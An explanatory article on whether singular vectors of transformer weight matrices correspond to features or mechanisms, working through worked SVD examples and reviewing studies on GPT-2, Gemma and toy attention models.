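# Why the singular vectors of a single weight matrix can mislead about what a neural network does

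## What the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix shows

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, is a way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple terms, ordered by size. A neural network stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers, called weights, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations those weights carry out. Some use the SVD because it splits a matrix with perhaps millions of entries into pieces that a person can inspect one at a time. Researchers disagree about whether those pieces have anything to do with how the network computes.

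### Read, scale, write

Take a matrix W that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The SVD writes it as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

where r is the rank of W. Every v is a read direction (the textbook name is right singular vector), every u is a write direction (left singular vector), and every σ is a non-negative strength, the singular value. All the directions have length one. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. To apply a term to x, take the dot product of x with v, which measures how far x points along v, multiply by σ, and add that many copies of u to the output.

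A small matrix shows the arithmetic:

```
| 3  0 |     | 1.5  1.5 |     |  1.5  -1.5 |
| 4  5 |  =  | 4.5  4.5 |  +  | -0.5   0.5 |
```

The larger term on the right-hand side has strength √45, about 6.71. Its read direction is (0.71, 0.71), so it responds to the sum of the two inputs, and its write direction is (0.32, 0.95). The smaller term has strength √5, about 2.24. Its read direction is (0.71, −0.71), so it responds to the difference of the inputs, and its write direction is (0.95, −0.32). For the input (1, 0), the sum term contributes (1.5, 4.5) and the difference term contributes (1.5, −0.5). They add up to (3, 4), the same result as multiplying the input by the matrix directly.

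The sum of the k strongest terms in the SVD is the rank-k matrix closest to W in squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Eckart and Young published this result in 1936, and it is usually called the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, an online tutorial for interpretability researchers, sketches a proof and shows that the same truncation is also best when error is measured as the largest error on any input of length one. In the example, the squared entries add up to 50, and the sum term accounts for 45 of that. Dropping the difference term leaves an error of 5, and no rank-one matrix has a smaller error.

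This is an error in the entries of the matrix, however, and what matters to a network is the error in the outputs. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, points out that minimizing the one does not directly minimize the other. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) gives the relation between them. If the columns of X are the inputs that a layer receives, and W′ is the approximation, then

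‖WX − W′X‖² = tr((W − W′) C (W − W′)ᵀ), with C = XXᵀ.

The theorem's error measure is the special case in which C is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the inputs spread evenly in every direction. Real inputs rarely do. Dropping a single term causes an average squared error of σ² times the average of (v·x)². In the example, the difference term therefore matters more than the sum term when the average squared input along its read direction is more than nine times that along the sum term's. On the input (1, −1), the entire output comes from the difference term. According to *SAES-SVD* (2026), language models often lose a good deal of accuracy when engineers compress them by plain truncation, because it ignores the statistics of a layer's inputs.

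The theorem also gives no reason to think that a term is a unit of computation. Suppose an engineer wrote the same 2×2 matrix by hand to do two jobs: output (3, 4) when the first input is on, and output (0, 5) when the second input is on. Each job is a rank-one term, and the two add up to W. The SVD cannot return them because (3, 4) and (0, 5) are not at right angles. Its terms instead depend on the sum and the difference of the two inputs. There are infinitely many ways to write such a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, and the SVD selects one by requiring right angles on both sides (which leaves some freedom when two strengths are equal). Linear algebra alone cannot show whether the computations in a trained network also meet this requirement, because that depends on the network.

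### The matrices of a transformer

Most of the argument concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream, which is a running vector at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream's coordinate axes have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream along with every matrix that touches it would leave the network's behavior unchanged. The SVD is appealing partly because it finds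 directions from the matrix itself, without relying on those axes.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head compares the vector r at the current position with the vector s at another visible position by computing the score rᵀW_QᵀW_K s, where W_Q and W_K are its query and key weights. A softmax turns the scores for all visible positions into proportions that add up to one. The head then multiplies W_O W_V s by the proportion for s and adds the result to the current position, where W_V and W_O are its value and output weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a head as having two matrices: the QK matrix W_QᵀW_K, which determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix W_O W_V, which determines what it copies from there. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

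Both matrices have one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream, which has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions. Their rank is much lower, since it cannot exceed the head's internal width, often 64 or 128, so each matrix has at most that many singular terms. In a QK matrix, both directions of a term read from the residual stream and neither writes to it, because the product is a score. Each term adds σ(u·r)(v·s) to that score, with u applied to the vector r at one position and v to the vector s at the other.

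The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately and computes W_out f(W_in x). The input matrix W_in maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The function f then acts on each neuron separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output matrix W_out maps the result back into the stream. So a neuron also has a read direction, its row of W_in, and a write direction, its column of W_out. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares neurons with singular vectors and lists the differences: neurons pass through a nonlinearity, usually outnumber the dimensions, and overlap, whereas singular terms are linear, no more numerous than the rank, and at right angles to one another. The tutorial gives these differences as a reason to expect singular vectors to be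 easy to interpret. They could equally be a reason for doubt, if the units a network uses are more like neurons in these respects. An SVD of W_in or W_out alone also covers only one side of the nonlinearity.

A normalization step rescales the stream before a layer uses it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which many newer models use instead, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Both then normally multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling that varies with the input. At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix turns the final stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and these scores determine the model's probabilities for the next token.

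### From a singular vector to a list of words

The unembedding can also attach words to a direction. A researcher can compute the SVD of a head's OV matrix, pick a write direction u, and multiply it by the unembedding. This gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, or about 50,000 numbers in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers still use a great deal. The researcher then sorts the numbers and reads the top ten or twenty tokens. A high number means that writing along u would raise that token's score if u reached the end of the network directly, with no later layer responding to it. The bottom of the list is also worth reading, because flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the term unchanged.

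Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, worked out this kind of projection for transformer weights, including those of single neurons, and the same method applies to singular vectors. For read directions, the algebra calls for an inverse of the embedding matrix, but they found that the top few tokens in a list made with the standard pseudo-inverse represent the vector poorly. They therefore multiply by the embedding matrix itself, which in GPT-2 is also the unembedding matrix. This works decently in practice, but it makes the token list for a read direction an approximation, even if later layers are ignored. Some singular vectors have no such token list. The write directions of W_in, for example, are patterns over neurons and do not lie in the residual stream.

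Suppose the output of the same 2×2 matrix goes to a vocabulary of four tokens, with unembedding vectors (0.2, 1.0) for "snow", (0.3, 0.9) for "rain", (1.0, −0.2) for "court" and (0.9, −0.3) for "judge".

| Token | Score along the sum term's write direction | Score along the difference term's write direction |
|---|---|---|
| snow | 1.01 | −0.13 |
| rain | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| court | 0.13 | 1.01 |
| judge | 0.00 | 0.95 |

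The decomposition uses only the weights, so the obvious labels for its terms, "weather" for the sum and "law" for the difference, may not describe what the matrix does to the inputs it actually receives. If those inputs always have two equal coordinates, the difference term adds nothing to the output for any of them.

### What a label can claim

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions in activation space, the space of the vectors that a network computes as it runs. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) also requires the representation to have some functional role in the model.

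A mechanism is a part of the network's computation that we can describe well enough to correctly predict what happens when we remove or change it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps in several neurons spread across several layers. Deleting the mechanism that stores this fact should change the output only where the network relies on it.

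Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, which forces some of the feature directions to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts a definition that also requires a single decoder to be able to recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

The sentence "this singular vector is about weather" can mean at least three things. The weakest reading is that a person can name a theme in the vector's token list. Checking this takes only the weights and a reader, and many singular vectors in GPT-2 pass. A stronger reading is that the vector matches a feature the network represents. Testing this requires activations from text with and without weather in it, and a check that the vector lies along the feature's own direction and isn't merely correlated with it. The strongest reading is that the vector is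 a step the network uses to produce its behaviour, which has to be tested by intervention. If removing the vector's term from the matrix doesn't change the model's predictions about rain, that is evidence against the claim, even if the token list is clearly about weather.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The lowest level requires only that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations, and the highest requires an account that correctly predicts the results of new interventions. A list of tokens with a nameable theme does not reach even the lowest level, because it involves no activations. For claims higher on the scale, Shi and colleagues warn that recovering a feature's direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it, since a network may represent something without using it. An unreadable token list is also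 poor evidence that a singular vector does nothing, because a vector that helps the network track position in a sentence could be essential and still have a list that looks like noise.

Researchers look for features or mechanisms in a network's weights in roughly three ways, two of which start from singular vectors. Some hold that singular vectors are close enough to the network's own features or mechanisms to identify these from the weights without running the model. Franco and colleagues treat an attention head's singular vectors as candidate features that researchers must then look for in the activations. Braun and colleagues, and later Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead train a set of components that add up to the parameters of the whole network, because a mechanism may span several matrices and a single matrix may take part in more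 mechanisms than it has singular vectors.

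## The case for reading singular vectors directly

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, took the SVD of the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, turned the singular vectors into token lists, and found that most of the lists made sense. They posted the result on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety. Several papers from 2026 use much of the same reasoning to make a similar case, some with newer models.

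### Why a singular vector might be a feature

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Millidge and Black supposed, as many researchers do, that networks store features as directions spread over many neurons. They then needed a way to find those directions.

Millidge and Black's solution relied on the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and add to it through linear maps, so the nonlinear functions all sit inside the layers. If layers communicate this linearly, features are probably directions in the stream, and the matrices that read and write the stream have to act on those directions. A matrix has the largest effect on an input of a given length along its strongest singular directions. They therefore expected at least some of these singular directions in a trained network to line up with its features.

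They offered the last step as a hypothesis about training. A matrix is linear, but it can still do two jobs whose directions are not at right angles, as the 2×2 example showed. In the discussion under their post, they conceded that their method could not rule out the possibility that a network does its real semantic processing along directions that each mix several singular directions.

Millidge and Black also had a practical reason to want the method to work. A model's weights are fixed and known before anyone runs it, while its possible inputs are endless. An analyst could inspect the weights as a programmer checks source code without executing it, and they suggested this as a low-resource first line of defence against harmful behaviour. They acknowledged that weights describe the transformations a model could apply, not the ones it applies to a particular text, and that they probably reveal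 more about average behaviour than about the extreme behaviour that matters most for safety.

### The lists in GPT-2

Millidge and Black worked mostly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. In layer 22, the OV matrix of head 10 seemed to be about written culture. Its second singular vector corresponded to words for writing, its third and fourth to recordings, its fifth and sixth to journals, newspapers and reading, and its seventh to social media, especially Twitter. In head 3 of the same layer, individual vectors had clear but unrelated themes, such as frost, rain, dogs, and killing and the undead. Other heads gave mostly noise. The MLP matrices mixed more topics than the heads did. In one of them, the third singular vector was about politics and the fourth about online business. The two ends of a vector usually covered different aspects of one topic, and sometimes opposites, such as fire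 and ice.

They estimated that about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers were highly interpretable. To get firmer numbers, they labelled 960 directions by hand, taking the first 40 from each layer's W_in matrix. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected lists with two clear themes and most of the vague ones. The labelling took about six hours, or some 20 seconds per direction.

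They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of both MLP matrices in every layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large. In one prompt, they asked GPT-3 what a direction's words had in common, allowing "nothing" as an answer. In a second prompt, they asked whether the proposed theme was right, and they counted a direction as readable only if it passed both checks. The share of readable directions tended to rise in later layers, often from 40–50% to 80–90%.

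In both the hand labels and GPT-3's labels, later layers are easier to read, but the two sets differ on which singular vectors are readable. By hand, the first vector was unreadable, the middle ones were the most readable, and readability then declined. GPT-3 found a flat 70–80% across all 30. Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency. They had no correct labels to check against, sometimes preferred GPT-3's judgement to their own, and thought GPT-3 leaned towards finding themes that weren't there. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, though a labeller would have to be very lenient to pass 70% of a set of meaningless lists.

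Their other reservations concern where the method stops working:

- It had much less success with QK matrices. Millidge and Black guessed that these do syntactic work. A head that looks for the previous token, whatever that token is, has no reason to prefer any topic.
- The first singular vector of an OV matrix usually tracked word frequency, with the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other.
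- By about layer 5, counting down from the top, most vectors had become unreadable, and the readable ones more often concerned punctuation, word endings or fragments of words.
- In the MLP matrices, which have far more singular vectors than a head does, the lists had lost their themes by about the hundredth vector.

Davis Brown, who had applied the SVD to image networks, replied that the top direction was the least interpretable there too. In VGG-16, an image classifier, it tended to respond to something like fur or hair, a texture that many classes share. This is awkward for a method that ranks directions by strength, because the strongest direction should matter most.

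### Deleting "fire"

A token list is made without running the model on any input, so Millidge and Black also tested the effect of deleting a term. They chose a term in head 3 of layer 22 whose list was about fire and subtracted it from the head's OV matrix, replacing W with W − σuvᵀ. They then gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The probability of "fire" fell substantially more than when they deleted other terms of the matrix. Deleting the term they had labelled "ice" made "fire" more likely.

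Suppose the head gives proportion p of its attention to a position whose vector is x, and let e be the unembedding vector for "fire". Ignoring later layers and the final normalization, the term then adds pσ(v·x)(u·e) to the score for "fire". The token list gives only the last factor, u·e. The experiment gives evidence that the model used these terms, which no token list could provide. It shows that v·x was also large enough to matter on this prompt, and that the "fire" term raised the score while the "ice" term lowered it.

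The removal test is weaker evidence that the singular term is the right unit, because removing any rank-one piece of the matrix that writes towards "fire" on that prompt will lower the word's score. Removing a blend of the fire term and the term about dogs would lower it too. Millidge and Black compared the fire term with the other singular terms of the same matrix, which shows that the SVD had separated "fire" from the other topics in that head. They did not compare it with pieces from a different way of dividing the matrix.

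Deleting one term also rarely changed GPT-2's overall behavior, which the researchers attributed to other heads and layers doing similar work. A reader proposed a tougher test. It would remove every write direction in the network that corresponds to "fire" from the direct path to the output, then check whether the model gets worse at sentences where "fire" is the next word. The researchers liked the idea and said they were working on something similar.

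### Detectors and effectors

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the direct view, and it is about MLP layers. It presents reading singular vectors directly as an alternative to training a second model to explain the first. The best-known method of that kind is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Xue and Andrzejak object that these second models are slow to train and only approximate the original. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, made the paper a Spotlight, which places it in the top 2.2% of 23,918 submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026).

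Xue and Andrzejak call each singular term a Detector-Effector Unit, with the read direction as the detector and the write direction as the effector. These are new names for parts of the SVD. They also introduce Subspace Contribution Analysis, which measures how much each unit contributes directly to a particular prediction. They report that, in GPT-2 models of several sizes, this method identifies the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that need training.

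If a is the vector of neuron activations, a term of W_out adds σ(v·a)u to the residual stream. Its direct contribution to the score of a token with unembedding vector e is usually defined as σ(v·a)(u·e), again leaving aside the final normalization. This measure improves on a token list because it depends on the input. Even a term with a very clear list has a direct contribution of zero on a text where v·a is zero. The measure leaves out any effects the term has through later layers.

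Faithfulness to the original weights can be a reason to prefer the SVD to a trained stand-in such as a sparse autoencoder, but not to other exact ways of splitting a matrix. The singular terms add up to the matrix exactly, while a sparse autoencoder leaves some approximation error. But an MLP's own neurons also add up to W_out exactly, as did the two hand-written jobs in the 2×2 example. In each case, the contributions to a prediction sum to the same total.

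A large contribution may not reflect a function either. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, illustrates this with a one-layer transformer completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The score for each candidate token is an exact sum of three parts, one from the current token, one from attention and one from the MLP, but the sum does not show which weights improve predictions in at least some contexts and which produce noise that the model tolerates. A sum over singular terms has the same limitation.

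Researchers have also read singular vectors directly outside language models. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) takes the SVD of the attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and interprets the terms in the same way as the GPT-2 work. Neither method requires data.

### A proposal to audit the output matrix

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) makes the boldest practical claim for direct reading, that developers should inspect the SVD of a model's unembedding before releasing the model. The unembedding has one row per vocabulary token, so each write direction gives every token a score. An auditor can sort the scores and read the top tokens without further projection. The procedure takes five lines of code, and Miyashita used it to examine the first 30 directions in each of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B.

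Many of the lists have a clear theme. In GPT-OSS-120B, the list for one direction contains words in capitals such as "INTERNAL", "VALID" and "RESULT", and the list for the next contains programming terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". Gemma has a direction for French plural adjectives and another for adverbs such as "ironically" and "needlessly". Several of its most coherent directions are for English words spelled with the long s, which printers stopped using around 1800. Qwen has several directions for Korean characters, along with some lists that Miyashita judged unfit to print. The unprinted lists appear in both the base model and the version that Alibaba trained further to follow instructions, so Miyashita concludes that the problem began in pretraining and that later alignment training did not remove it.

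Miyashita never ran the models, so the paper cannot show that any of these lists affects what a model writes. It leaves that question for future work. A direction in the unembedding affects the output only when the final residual vector points along it. How often that happens, and on which prompts, depends on all the earlier layers.

This gap is serious for an audit, as the Gemma results show. Miyashita found the same token lists in the base and instruction-tuned models, with almost identical coherence scores, and inferred that the ability to follow instructions must come from changes elsewhere in the network. The audit therefore can't be used to distinguish two models that behave differently. Similarly, Qwen could have learned never to use an offensive list that remains in its unembedding.

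The lists are also weak evidence about the training data. Miyashita takes the long-s words as a sign that Google trained Gemma on a large volume of old books. But these words appear in the list for the strongest direction in Gemma's unembedding, among others, and in GPT-2's heads the strongest direction usually ran from the most common tokens to the rarest. Long-s spellings are presumably rare in modern text, so the list could be the rare end of a frequency scale. Miyashita's code prints only one end of each direction, and printing the other would be an easy way to start telling the two explanations apart.

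Gemma's fifth and sixth directions also have long-s lists, with many of the same words. The SVD guarantees that two write directions are at right angles across all 256,000 tokens, but their top fifteen tokens can still overlap, so three directions can appear to share one meaning.

Miyashita scores coherence by the average cosine similarity between the unembedding vectors of a list's top 20 tokens. Some of that similarity is built in, because the tokens made the list by having large components along the same direction. A high score means that the model gives those tokens similar logits in most contexts, which is useful to know about the matrix, but it doesn't show whether the direction is a unit of computation.

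The paper checks its method against outside knowledge only once, using glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically because they rarely appeared in its training data. Miyashita adds up each token's absolute scores across all directions, weighted by strength, and flags tokens that fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. In GPT-OSS-120B, this flags a well-known Chinese glitch token along with 9,818 other tokens, nearly 5% of the vocabulary. Miyashita has not yet measured how many of those others cause erratic behavior. Because the method takes very little computation, it may still be useful for choosing which tokens a person should look at first, a more modest use that Miyashita also suggests.

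### Readable topics without a neural network

Someone commenting on the GPT-2 post pointed out that the SVD was producing readable topics long before there were language models to apply it to. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, starts with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each document. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the document, usually with some weighting to reduce the influence of very common words. The SVD of the table then gives groups of related words. A toy table is enough to show it:

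| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| court | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| judge | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| snow | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| rain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The strongest term has strength 5 and gives equal scores to "court" and "judge" and zero to the other words. The next has strength 3 and gives equal scores to "snow" and "rain" and zero to the rest. Most people would label these terms "law" and "weather", and the labels would fairly describe which words occur together. But the table doesn't compute anything, so neither term can be a step in a computation.

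A language model's weights could acquire readable themes in a similar way. When training corrects a prediction, the part of the update to W_out that comes through the direct path is proportional to

(e_correct − Σ pₜ eₜ) aᵀ

where e_correct is the unembedding vector of the right token, the sum is the average of all the tokens' unembedding vectors weighted by the model's probabilities pₜ, and a is the vector of neuron activations (the formula ignores normalization). Each update therefore pushes the output towards the token that should have come next. Texts about weather tend to activate overlapping sets of neurons and to need words like "snow" and "rain", so over many updates the matrix may well develop a strong direction that those words share.

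This would make the theme real without making the singular vector a mechanism. The matrix may have learned to complete "as white as" with "snow" and "it was pouring with" with "rain" through two separate computations that use different neurons. The singular vector would then be roughly an average of the two, and its list would plainly be about weather, even though neither computation uses exactly that direction.

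As a control, Millidge and Black applied their method to matrices of random Gaussian numbers and found no themes. This rules out the worry that people can see a theme in any list of tokens, or that the unembedding produces one from any direction. Training must have put something into the model's matrices that makes their singular vectors readable.

The random-matrix control cannot show what training put into the weights. A random matrix lacks both the network's mechanisms and any trace of which words occur together, so it would be unreadable whichever of the two makes the trained matrix readable. A sharper control would keep the trained matrix and change only the directions. One could replace the 20 strongest write directions with 20 random combinations of them that are still at right angles to one another, then have someone label both sets without knowing which is which. If the labels were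 equally good, there would be nothing special about the singular vectors beyond the space they span.

There is some reason to expect the singular vectors to give more readable word lists than random combinations would. An equal blend of a weather direction and a law direction should give a list with both kinds of word in it, and Millidge and Black rejected such lists when they labelled by hand. Most singular vectors in the later layers passed. But beating random combinations would not show that the singular vectors are the right directions, because the singular vectors of the toy word table would beat them too. The commenter also recalled that latent semantic analysis gives readable topics "at least if you use varimax rotation", a procedure that replaces the singular directions with combinations of them that each involve fewer words. If people needed the rotation to make the topics clear,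 the SVD had found the right space but the wrong directions within it.

Random matrices can also serve as a baseline for the singular values. If a matrix has m rows and n columns of independent random entries with standard deviation s, and m is larger than n, nearly all its singular values lie between s(√m − √n) and s(√m + √n). For a matrix the size of W_in in GPT-2 medium, 4,096 by 1,024, that range is 32s to 96s. Values well outside it are a sign that training has changed the matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) applied the Marchenko–Pastur law, which predicts how the values are distributed within this range, to the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. Some types of matrix departed substantially from the prediction while others stayed close to their random starting point, and the pattern was similar across layers. Such a comparison can help a researcher avoid interpreting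 matrices that training has barely changed. It is no better than the token lists at distinguishing mechanisms from word statistics, because both would change the singular values.

### Using a token list as a prediction

A token list gives one testable prediction, which is that adding the write direction to the residual stream should raise the scores of the tokens at the top of the list. Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*. They added a multiple of each direction to the stream, recorded the change in every token's score for the next word, and compared the ranking of the changes with the list. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the list predicted the order perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't predict the order at all.

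| Layers | Directions from the MLP output matrix | Directions from the attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

For MLP directions in the first six layers, the list has almost no predictive value, presumably because later layers transform whatever the early ones write. The human labellers also found the early layers hardest to read. The high correlation at the last MLP is less impressive because only the final normalization and the unembedding follow it. The list comes from those same two steps, so almost any direction should do well there. Manvi and Tajreen report no steering results for random directions, which would have shown how much of the correlation depends on the SVD.

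Manvi and Tajreen mainly argue for dividing the matrix's columns into blocks, usually of 512, and taking the SVD of each block separately. To compare this with a single SVD of the whole matrix, they measured what share of a layer's output, in squared length, lies along each direction on text from Wikipedia. In the MLP output matrices they list from before the last layer, the share averaged 11–17% for directions from the blocks and 1–2% for singular vectors of the whole matrix. They conclude that a single SVD summarizes the matrix badly.

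The comparison is unfair to the whole-matrix vectors. They are at right angles to one another, so their shares of the output can add up to at most 100%. Manvi and Tajreen's default settings take two directions from each of 18 blocks, and 36 directions at right angles can average at most 2.8%. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so the same part of the output can be counted many times. If both sets contained 36 directions, the whole-matrix vectors' 1.6% average in layers 6 and 18 would mean that together they accounted for more than half of the matrix's output.

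## The case for singular vectors as candidates to be tested on activations

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and a feature could lie along any direction in it. The QK matrix of one attention head has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors with nonzero singular values. If the features that a head responds to lie close to these vectors, researchers can search at most 64 pairs of directions instead of the whole space, then use activations to test which pairs matter on a given text. Franco and colleagues defend this approach.

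Other researchers had used singular vectors this way before anyone had explained why it should work. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found low-dimensional channels between heads with this method. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) reported that the signals between GPT-2 small's heads very often involve only a few singular vectors. Franco and colleagues wanted to know why a singular vector would match a feature at all, and how several could do so at once, since singular vectors are orthogonal and features need not be.

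### A network with visible features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues built a small network whose features they could observe. They started from the autoencoder in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input is a list of N feature strengths. Each feature is present with probability p and, if present, has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network learns a direction wᵢ in D dimensions for each feature i and adds up the directions of the features present, weighted by their strengths. The sum stands in for a token's vector. The network then estimates the original list from this vector. When N is larger than D, the resulting superposition causes some error in the recovered strengths.

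They added one attention head to this setup. It compares a query token r with several key tokens s through the score rᵀΩs, where Ω is the head's QK matrix. The researchers chose which pairs of features should attract attention and specified in a table T how much each pair should add to the score. The head learns to match the attention pattern that T produces. Training minimizes the sum of the errors in recovering the features and in matching the attention pattern, so the network learns its feature directions and its QK matrix together.

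In the simplest run, the network had 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without the head, the features settled into ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. Franco and colleagues then added the head and rewarded it for attending when feature w₀ was in the query and w₁ was in the key. After training, Ω had only one large singular value, with its u along w₀ and its v along w₁. Both features were also now at right angles to the other 18, which shared the remaining eight dimensions.

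The attention error explains why the singular vectors line up. The score w₀ᵀΩw₁ has to be large, while the score for any other feature paired with w₁ has to be small, so training pushes Ωw₁ towards w₀. By the same reasoning, it pushes Ωᵀw₀ towards w₁. If Ω sends w₁ to a multiple of w₀, and Ωᵀ sends w₀ to a multiple of w₁, then w₁ and w₀ are a pair of singular vectors by definition.

The reconstruction error explains the right angles. A feature is harder to recover when it overlaps with other features, and the features can move to reduce this overlap, with the singular vectors moving along with them. Franco and colleagues prove a version of this for two pairs of features. They hold Ω fixed, assume that the first pair already lies along singular vectors, and add a penalty for overlap. If the second pair can contribute equally well to the attention pattern at right angles to the first, then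 it is at right angles in the optimal solution to the training problem.

They also trained a network with 100 features in 50 dimensions and asked the head to respond to 20 pairs, with target scores falling from 26 to 7. All 40 features ended up along singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the target scores. In a smaller run with four pairs, they watched this happen. The first singular vector reached its final position around step 1,500, close to a feature that had hardly moved. The next singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000, and its feature then abruptly aligned with it.

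Alignment persisted across changes in the number of features, the width of the head, the number of keys, the random seed and the balance between the two errors. It also appeared in a head with rotary position encoding, and for most singular vectors even when the head had more features to respond to than dimensions. It broke down when features occurred with a probability of about 0.038 or lower, because useful pairs then came up too seldom for the network to learn them. Many features of real text, such as a mention of a particular city, occur in far fewer than one token in 25. This threshold probably does not carry over to language models, because they train on vastly more examples, but the default probability of 0.52 is still much higher than is typical in ordinary language.

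A toy network with one head can also rearrange its features to suit that head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads that share a 768-dimensional stream. If every head used all 64 of its singular terms for different features, there would be over 9,000 pairs of features, too many for all the features to be at right angles in 768 dimensions. Franco and colleagues leave open how a model with many heads divides its directions among features.

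### What a head reads when features overlap

Suppose the features stay fixed and only the head can change. Let the columns of X be the features that can appear in the query, and the columns of Y those that can appear in the keys. Define Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ. Because features in this setup appear independently and equally often, Σ_X is proportional to the covariance of the query tokens, so it shows how far their activations spread in each direction. The head should respond to feature x₁ in the query together with y₁ in the key. According to Theorem 1, the trained QK matrix is

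Ω = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

for some positive number α. This matrix has rank one. Its singular vectors point along Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁, and these are generally different directions from x₁ and y₁.

A case with two features shows what the inverse does. Let x₁ = (1, 0) mean that a token is a name, and let x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) mean that it starts with a capital letter. The two overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. Then

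```
Σ_X  =  | 1.36  0.48 |        Σ_X⁻¹x₁  =  (1, -0.75)
        | 0.48  0.64 |
```

Scaled to length one, the singular vector is (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product is 0.8 with the name feature and zero with the capital-letter feature, so the head responds to names but not to capitals. A head that read along x₁ would get 1 from a name but also 0.6 from any capitalized word. The tilt removes that 0.6, but it misleads anyone who takes the singular vector for the name feature. Adding (0.8, −0.6) to a token's vector would add 1.25 units of the name feature and subtract 0.75 units of the capital-letter feature.

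Theorem 1 is about the direction a head uses to detect a feature, which can differ from the direction that represents it. The two coincide exactly when x₁ is an eigenvector of Σ_X. Franco and colleagues single out the case in which the features spread evenly, so that Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and every direction is an eigenvector. The two also coincide when x₁ is at right angles to every other feature, as in the toy network. When they differ, multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X recovers the feature's direction. In the example, Σ_X(0.8, −0.6) = (0.8, 0), which lies along x₁. For a real model, this correction requires data, since the weights do not contain the covariance of the activations.

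The formal theorem is narrower than the informal summary in the body of the paper. In the summary, the target score is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. In the proof, the target comes from a "teacher" head whose QK matrix already has the form α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ. A student head that matches the teacher's attention on every input must have the same scores up to a constant, and Franco and colleagues show that it must then have the same matrix. This proves that training has a single best solution, but they assume the inverse covariances rather than derive them. The assumption is reasonable because this matrix is the least-squares solution to the problem of scoring 1 for the chosen pair of features and 0 for every other pair. With more features than dimensions, usually no matrix can do that exactly, and a head trained on the exact rule with a softmax might learn a somewhat different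 approximation.

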